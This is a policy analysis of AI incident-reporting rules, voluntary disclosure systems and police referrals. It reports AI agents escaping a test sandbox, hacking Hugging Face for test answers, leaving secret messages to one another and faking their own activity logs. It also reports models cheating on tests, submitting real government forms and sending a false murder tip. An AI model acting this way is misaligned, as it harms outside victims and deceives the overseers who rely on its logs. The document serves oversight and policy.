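*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that a law requiring reports only of mass harm adds little to what the government and the public would already know. The government and the public would usually know about the deaths without a report, but they might not know the cause. If a cyberattack killed 60 people, a report might be the only evidence that an AI model had carried it out.

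New York first defined incidents more broadly. According to a New York State Legislature text, the first version of the RAISE Act covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as certain autonomous actions by a model, even if nobody was hurt. The amendments replaced this definition with California's four-part one.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intrusion came from its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills in a closed test environment, with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test,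 apparently without being told to. By the time OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it.

Nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could have been reportable in California only under the deception part of the definition, which requires three elements.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. An outside investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it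 was in July.

SB 53 requires companies to report a model's deception only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, and the law's wording supports them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

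Arnold and Llerena think materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to establish. The breach showed that agents could attack a company on their own, but it caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office's conclusion about the breach is defensible under the law's current text, mainly because of the third element.

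The test has a flaw regardless of this case. The developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and what the episode implies about catastrophic risk before it knows whether a report is due. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials need reports to answer such questions. The developer also makes this initial decision alone, so the office may never learn of an event the developer judges to be below the threshold.

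The other rules for AI companies give different results:

| Rule | Was a report due? |
|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force; the same definition would raise the same doubts |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same definition and the same doubts |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not, because a hacking test is not one of the Act's high-risk uses |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the AI Office regards the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, which needs no injury |

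OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. This does not prove that OpenAI thought it was required to notify them. Still, the event fits the EU's category of cybersecurity breach far better than it fits anything in the state definition.

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, believes that SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but its leaders have since called for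 SB 53 to be strengthened.

### Duties that apply to any company

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes some general duties that US companies have to disclose incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. It must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and the likely effect on its finances. Private companies have no such duty. A large public company could also decide that a serious safety failure had cost too little to matter to investors.

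All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. Federal laws add duties in fields such as health care and finance. In the Hugging Face case, any such notice would probably have come from Hugging Face, which held the data. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether customer data had been taken. Such notices cover the exposed data and need not explain why an AI agent sought it.

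The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company after it has concealed known dangers or misdescribed its safeguards, but this power does not require companies to report incidents.

These duties leave a gap where early warnings would be most useful. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose that its agents misbehaved in a test if they exposed no personal data and cost investors nothing. If OpenAI's agents had left the test environment and then stopped, Hugging Face would have had no intrusion to detect, and the public might never have learned of the escape.

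### Bills in Congress

The shared definitions in H.R. 9333, the June 2026 House bill, would help an agency combine reports from several fields. The separate catalogues and state laws do not currently allow this.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. The federal bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An earlier draft had allowed 15 days.

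The bill uses California's term but drops most of the requirement for harm. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, or loss of control of a model, even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified as loss of control. An agent that left its test environment and did nothing else would probably qualify too.

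The bill specifies little of what a report must contain and leaves the rest to later regulations. It provides no money for the work and gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, including one used only inside a company, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days at first and 90 under a final order, but officials would have limited power to investigate whether it was justified.

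The FRONTIER Act would also displace state laws on incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. This would be an improvement for events like the Hugging Face one. But states would no longer receive reports directly, and if a court struck down the federal reporting duties but kept the displacement of state laws, nobody would receive reports.

Neither bill had become law by mid-September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella found no federal statute aimed at AI developers. In November, New York was still preparing to enforce its own law.

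China already requires broader and faster reporting, though mostly for other purposes. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to tell the authorities about illegal content and users who break the law. Rules on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours. The cybersecurity rules could cover an AI-driven break-in on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, but they concern damage to networks and data, not the behaviour of a model.

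### Near misses, investigations and preserved data

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for the state and EU rules. Three of them would change which events reach an agency:

- Developers should report near misses.
- They should report incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Policymakers should require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something.

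The Hugging Face breach was not a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition, because it harmed a company not involved in the test. Adding near misses to SB 53 would therefore not cover similar breaches if the law still measured harm by injuries and billions of dollars. The amendment would also have to lower that threshold or make loss of control reportable on its own.

The recommendation on internal use should be read similarly, because SB 53 already applies to unreleased models and its report form has an entry for internal use. Few internal events qualify as reportable incidents, since they rarely injure anyone. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' best internal models to be more capable than their public ones and to run with fewer safeguards, so outsiders may be unable to see the events that most interest officials.

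Identifying the agent matters because the victim and the developer usually have different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agent days later. If OpenAI had not looked, or had chosen not to disclose the link, Hugging Face's report would have described an unknown attacker.

The brief also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood access for an investigation, and they discovered the faked logs. But the access covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had responded. A regulator would start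 with those questions. The investigation announced by California's attorney general can cover them, but its purpose is to enforce the law, and it may not lead to published technical lessons.

In aviation, one body takes confidential hazard reports from crews, and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can compel evidence. A similar federal body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, began work in 2022 without a statute or the power to compel evidence. It published a critical report on a breach at Microsoft in 2024, and the government disbanded it in January 2025 while it was examining another case. An investigator for AI would probably need a law that establishes it and sets out its powers.

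Investigators also need records, and GovAI recommends that rules specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it does not require them to keep incident logs. The faked logs make such a rule more urgent, because a developer needs to keep at least one copy of its logs where its agents cannot change it. The closest existing rule is Article 73's ban on altering a system before informing the authorities, but it covers only high-risk systems.

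For the most important events, a preservation rule would have to cover the agents' instructions, a full record of their actions, the exact model version and the settings of the test environment. An investigator could use this information to answer questions that Arnold and Llerena raise about the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard the environment was to escape, whether strong pressures in the task provoked the behaviour, and whether there were earlier warnings. The four entries on the state report form would not be enough to answer any of these questions.

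GovAI also recommends that developers plan fixes, that someone check the fixes and share the lessons across the industry, and that policymakers pilot a safe harbour for companies that report early and candidly. The EU rules do not require developers to share lessons with one another.

### The risk of too many reports

The main argument against broader reporting requirements is that the added volume could make serious reports harder to find. Regulators in other industries have struggled with volume. The FDA accepted spreadsheets from device makers to cope with it, and NHTSA had one employee to screen every consumer complaint.

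AI could produce even more reports, because small acts of disobedience by models are common. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 internal tasks a week, and an agent does something outside its instructions in one task in 200. If every such act counted as a near miss, the developer would file 500 reports a week. An official who spent 15 minutes on each would need 125 hours, which is the work of about three full-time staff. With ten such developers, the regulator would need about 31 staff for first readings alone, compared with the 41 who worked in NHTSA's entire defects office in 2015.

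These figures are invented, but they show that the number of reports depends on which incidents the law covers. If it covered only agents that got outside the company's own systems, and that happened in one task in a million, the same developer would file about five reports a year. Even a small state office could handle that many, and the reports would include the Hugging Face breach.

Arnold and Llerena would combine a wider definition with less paperwork. Developers could send a simple notice at once and a fuller account after containing the incident. They could report less urgent events periodically, in aggregate, and regulators could drop a type of event from the list once they understood it well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise treats how to sort incident information as one of California's early design choices, and concludes that the state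 will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

A state could track minor events by requiring each large developer to add a count of near misses by type to its quarterly summary of internal risk, along with the number of agent tasks as a measure of exposure. New York's office might be able to do this by regulation, but California would probably need a new law. The FDA's experience with summary reports suggests that the state would also need the right to check a sample of the underlying records, because device makers sometimes entered several events as one.

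### No published counts

No agency appears to have published the number of reports it has received under any of these laws. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for California's reporting system, links to the portal but gives no figures. The reports are exempt from public-records requests in both California and New York. California must produce annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. These summaries will cover only incidents that the responsible state office has reviewed.

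A low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A count of zero could mean that no critical safety incident occurred, that a developer failed to detect one, or that it detected one and decided the definition did not apply. Under the office's interpretation, a summary for 2026 could truthfully report no incidents despite the Hugging Face breach.

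## Voluntary reports to government and among companies

Under the California office's reading of SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to the state. GovAI says the public has learned of recent incidents like this one only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents broke into, and government evaluators. American aviation has had a voluntary reporting system for fifty years, which collects reports of mistakes and close calls from the people involved.

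### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and survived. AVweb's *ASRS* recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, so TWA never learned of the problem.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, wanted pilots and controllers to report such errors. But it could also suspend their licences, which gave them a reason not to report, so it asked the space agency NASA to run the system. NASA had no regulatory or enforcement role and wanted the data for its research on human error. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes NASA as an "honest broker" between the two sides. The system opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still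 funds most of it, but NASA pays for the director, which is meant to protect the system's independence.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can all file. Boldmethod, a training site for pilots, and NASA's own briefings describe what happens to a report:

1. The reporter writes an account on a form. The top part, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
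2. NASA's analysts read the account and may phone the reporter to fill gaps.
3. They remove the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them.
4. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, then destroy the original, including electronic copies.
5. They warn the authorities about urgent hazards and add selected de-identified reports to a public database.

In return, the FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, although it may still record that they broke a rule. Under the conditions listed in NASA (2021), the reporter must have filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or events that reveal a lack of competence.

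According to an older NASA summary, the system has received more than 1.4 million reports and issued more than 6,000 safety alerts, about one for every 230 reports, and has never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to detect weak signals and form hypotheses, not as a tool for enforcement or a channel for whistleblowers.

As with reports of drug reactions, the number of pilot reports does not measure how often an error happens. Pilots are more likely to file if they expect trouble with the FAA, and they cannot report errors they never noticed.

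NASA's method of removing names would be harder to apply to AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes in the same types of aircraft, so a report without names could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an account of 1,200 test agents finding a hidden message board would point to OpenAI even if an analyst deleted the company's name. An AI version of the system would probably have to publish general lessons and keep most individual reports confidential.

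### What nine industries show

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The last column shows the choices made for NASA's system.

| Design choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
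| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, outside groups, governments | Aviation staff report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure |

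Few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the policy goal largely determines the other design choices. Fear of fines discourages the candid reports needed for learning, while accountability requires identifying who was responsible and having the power to act. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that policymakers may need several systems with one goal each. For AI, their example is a voluntary information-sharing channel like the FAA's, alongside a separate one through which citizens could report harms and prompt audits by regulators.

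The levels of risk describe how an incident develops. For example, an unguarded route from a company's test environment to the internet is a hazard. It becomes a hazardous situation once agents are working in the environment. If an agent gets out and stops, that is a near miss, and if it breaks into another company, that is a harm. The clearest argument for collecting near misses comes from aviation, where the United crew's escape in 1974 had the same cause as the later TWA crash.

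Voluntary reporting can be nearly complete in favourable conditions. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. The median study of drug reactions found that only 6% were reported. A bird strike often leaves visible evidence, and reporting one rarely means admitting a mistake, so a similar rate is unlikely when AI companies report failures of their own controls.

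Most of the wildlife reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had already filed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In a study of an emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, relatives and the hospital's risk managers found some that staff had not reported. That supports letting relatives report chatbot harms, as they can already report harms from drugs.

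### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

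Three of the practices concern reporting, and each has a different audience:

- **Coordinate with affected parties.** An organisation that an agent has broken into can check its own systems only if it knows about the break-in.
- **Notify government.** An agency that hears from several companies can notice a failure that each of them took for a one-off.
- **Share information publicly.** Researchers, smaller developers and potential victims have no other way to learn what went wrong.

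*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance recommends that companies investigate root causes and write after-action reports. Companies should also open a channel for reports from outsiders, since the victim may be the first to notice an intrusion.

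The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implied, but they must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. The event can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

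This definition covers much that the state laws leave out. Like the FRONTIER Act's definition, it would probably cover an agent that leaves its test environment and then does nothing. It could also cover an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, because the definition is not limited to hacking.

The definition also leaves out most of the harms that reach courts and hospitals. If a criminal uses hidden text to hijack an agent, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. A chatbot that agrees with a deluded user is usually replying as its operator deployed it to do. Jacob Irwin's case would therefore fall outside the definition, no matter how many messages he exchanged with ChatGPT.

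Companies must decide for themselves what "significant" means. The guidance advises them to set their own severity scores and lists severity scoring as an area for future work, so two companies could classify the same event differently. The NSA's announcement adds to the uncertainty by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), whereas the guidance does not require an effect on an outside party. If an agent falsified its own activity logs inside a laboratory, the incident would meet the guidance's definition but might not meet the announcement's. The guidance is the better basis for deciding whether to report because it contains the formal definition.

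### What the White House asked for

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created to coordinate policy on advanced AI, had made a broader demand. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

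On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the Force told all AI companies in a statement to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, work with the owners of affected systems, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It called this process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement.

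The demand has little legal weight. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders referred to an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an agent's escape.

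Companies still have reasons to comply. Michael has threatened to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated item on the site of Emergent, a software vendor.

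The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

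The system was still unfinished in November. On 2 November NIST published findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. At the end of the month, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decided what to report, when and how.

What mattered most to pilots in the aviation model was that NASA could not punish anyone who reported to it. The White House's approach differs because the Force's leaders include the head of a consumer protection agency that can sue companies, and they have told companies to cooperate with law enforcement. They also want early warnings, which depend on candour. In Wei and Heim's terms, the Force is pursuing both learning and accountability through one channel.

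If a company sends too little, a recipient without legal powers can't make it send more. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The Force could ask OpenAI for more, but no statute lets it compel an answer.

### When it happened, when the company knew, and when others were told

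Outsiders can date most of the steps in Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026, and those dates show that a report can be prompt by one measure and very late by another.

In one case, a model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

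In another, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip arrived on 18 July, according to a local television station cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police.

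| Step | False murder tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 18 July | May and August |
| Anthropic detected it | Late September | Late September |
| The affected agency heard from Anthropic | 7 October | 8 October |
| Anthropic published a report | 9 October | 9 October |

The police learned after 81 days that an AI model had written the tip. If "late September" means the 21st or later, at least 65 of those days passed before Anthropic knew, and at most 16 afterwards. The police criticised the delay in both detecting and reporting the event, but a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened it by 16 days at most.

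During that time, the evidence was split between the victim and the developer, as it had been after the Hugging Face breach. The police had the tip but apparently did not know where it came from, and Anthropic had the model's logs but had not noticed the action in them.

By contrast, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but took a month to tell the government. Better monitoring would not have shortened this delay, because it came after the discovery. OpenAI then reported the breach by emailing a general public inbox. According to Fischer and Presta, the company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

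Telling the public is a separate step from reporting to government or other companies. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to say so publicly, and did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic did better, publishing its report two days after telling the police. But the report gave few details about the other government agencies involved, and reporters learned from a State Department official how many visa applications the model had filed.

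An agency that asked for all of these dates could tell whether a company needed better monitoring or a faster way of contacting victims. It could also track the median time to detection quarterly. A company that improved its monitoring would at first look worse on that measure, because a thorough search of old logs turns up old incidents.

### What companies tell one another

NIST's May workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, aimed at learning and prevention, in which information can travel in any direction. An incident report, by contrast, is a formal notice of a particular event to a designated authority.

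The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could be dangerous.

Such an exchange could help companies warn one another, which United and TWA failed to do. If one company found that its test agents were leaving messages for one another, it could tell the others where to look without waiting for a public investigation. The companies can also share technical details that would help attackers if published.

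The Forum's exchanges are confidential, however, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have sent or whether a warning changed anyone's product. Developers outside the Forum do not receive the warnings, nor do the hospitals, police forces and software companies that an agent might affect. The agreement also focuses on large risks to public safety and national security, so it probably would not cover a rise in psychiatric admissions among chatbot users.

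### Published threat reports

In threat reports, companies publish part of what they know about how criminals, spies and propagandists have tried to misuse their models. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases.

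These reports help people who defend computer systems, because they explain an attacker's methods in enough detail for others to recognise them. They are also some of the only public evidence drawn from misuse records. But they are a poor measure of misuse, since the companies choose which cases to publish. A "network" in one of OpenAI's reports may be a single person or a large group of accounts, so a rise from 10 networks to 20 would not mean misuse had doubled.

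Anthropic separately publishes the number of accounts it bans, which comes closer to a total. But one person can open many accounts, and bans can rise because misuse has grown or because the company's software has improved. Readers also cannot calculate a rate without the number of active accounts over the same period.

Threat reports mostly cover what users did. Incidents in which the model itself misbehaved are covered in separate reports, such as Anthropic's October report and OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach. Harms to ordinary users, such as delusions encouraged by a chatbot, usually appear in neither kind of report.

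### Cases that nobody has found

A company can report only what it has detected. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have taken place in the summer of 2026. This is a guess, but companies have publicly described only a small number of such cases.

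A company could estimate how much it misses by planting test cases. Suppose that engineers add 20 simulated escapes to the logs without telling the monitoring team, and the team finds 12 of them, or 60%. If it finds 30 real escapes in the same logs, the estimated total is:

30 / 0.6 = 50

About 20 real escapes would then have gone unnoticed. With only 20 planted cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the true total could be anywhere from about 37 to 83. The method also assumes that real escapes are as easy to find as planted ones. Engineers can plant only the kinds of escape they have thought of, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

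If the agents had carried out 2 million tasks in that period, 50 escapes would be a rate of 25 per million. A company could publish that rate, along with the number of tasks and the share of planted cases its monitors caught, without naming a victim or explaining how any agent got out.

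## Reports to police about individual users

A police referral is a company's report to police or a similar body about an identified user. It is meant to stop one person from committing one act, and it is useless without a name, whereas a company can publish how often its agents escaped without naming anyone. If the company is wrong about the user, that user suffers the consequences.

Mistakes are more serious in police referrals than in harm surveillance. If a health department wrongly counts five cases in every hundred, its total is slightly too high, and a statistician who knows the error rate can correct it. If a company refers users to police with the same error rate, police may question or search people who planned nothing, and no later correction can undo that. WHO's guidelines advise keeping surveillance and enforcement apart, but harm surveillance and referrals can start from the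 same conversation logs. People who fear a referral may therefore stop typing the things that researchers would need to count.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and five students and a teacher at a school. The attack injured about two dozen others.

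OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The plaintiffs who have since sued OpenAI accept that outline but allege much more about what happened inside the company.

| Question | What OpenAI has confirmed | What the plaintiffs allege |
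|---|---|---|
| What did the company notice in June 2025? | An automated system detected the account, and staff reviewed it and found a breach of the usage policy | The system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| What did the reviewers conclude? | The company did not identify "credible and imminent planning" | Two employees saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities |
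| Why did nobody call the police? | The case fell below the company's threshold for a referral | Leaders overruled the safety staff and put the company's image ahead of public safety |

O'Leary also admitted in the letter that Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. The company found it only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. OpenAI had also loosened its referral criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the newer criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

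It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working on them with outside experts "several months ago", and Global News asked for the date but got no answer. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon, the minister, asked for something similar in March. He wanted the company to reassess, for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, every message it had flagged in the past year.

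### The lawsuits and the sealed messages

Victims' families filed several lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026. People who were present at the shooting, including students, filed thirty more complaints on 2 September, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI was to blame for the new cases because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on 21 September. Its central allegation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify police.

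By 19 November OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all of them. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. OpenAI had earlier argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover very little under the province's wrongful death rules.

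The conversations, which run to thousands of messages, would settle the dispute, but OpenAI wants them kept under seal. Without access to them, nobody outside the case can judge whether a careful reviewer should have foreseen an imminent attack or seen only a disturbing interest in guns.

Public bodies have also had trouble getting records. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the provincial government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, first asked OpenAI for information and then ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press,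 2026). The police have received data about the shooter, but ten months after the shooting, the officials who want to examine OpenAI's own decision are still arguing over access.

### What the law allows and what it demands

US federal law allows a company to warn the police but does not require it to. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing those messages, except when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar emergency exception.

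The word "emergency" limits what a cautious company will report to police. A user who writes about guns for weeks without naming a date may be dangerous without presenting an emergency, and a company that reports the user too early takes some legal risk. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's old threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which is close to the wording of the exception.

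A duty to warn would need another legal basis, and the plaintiffs look to a case about psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argued in October that ChatGPT had played a therapist's role for Van Rootselaar and that OpenAI therefore had a comparable duty. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

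The comparison has two other weaknesses for the plaintiffs. First, California's legislature later narrowed the therapist's duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the sealed messages may or may not contain such a threat. Second, Tarasoff shows the limits of reporting someone to the police. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go, but nobody warned the victim.

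A second lawsuit in California raises the same question with a known victim. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT deepened the paranoid beliefs of a former partner who stalked her, and that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings about him, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* (2026). Her lawyers filed an urgent request, the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), for an order cutting off the man's access and preventing him from opening new accounts. Such an order would require OpenAI to control its own product, which is a smaller step for a court than making the company report its customers.

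No court appears to have decided whether an AI company must warn anyone about a dangerous user. The judge could still dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases without a trial, and the public might then never see the evidence about what the reviewers recommended.

### The CyberTipline, an existing duty to report

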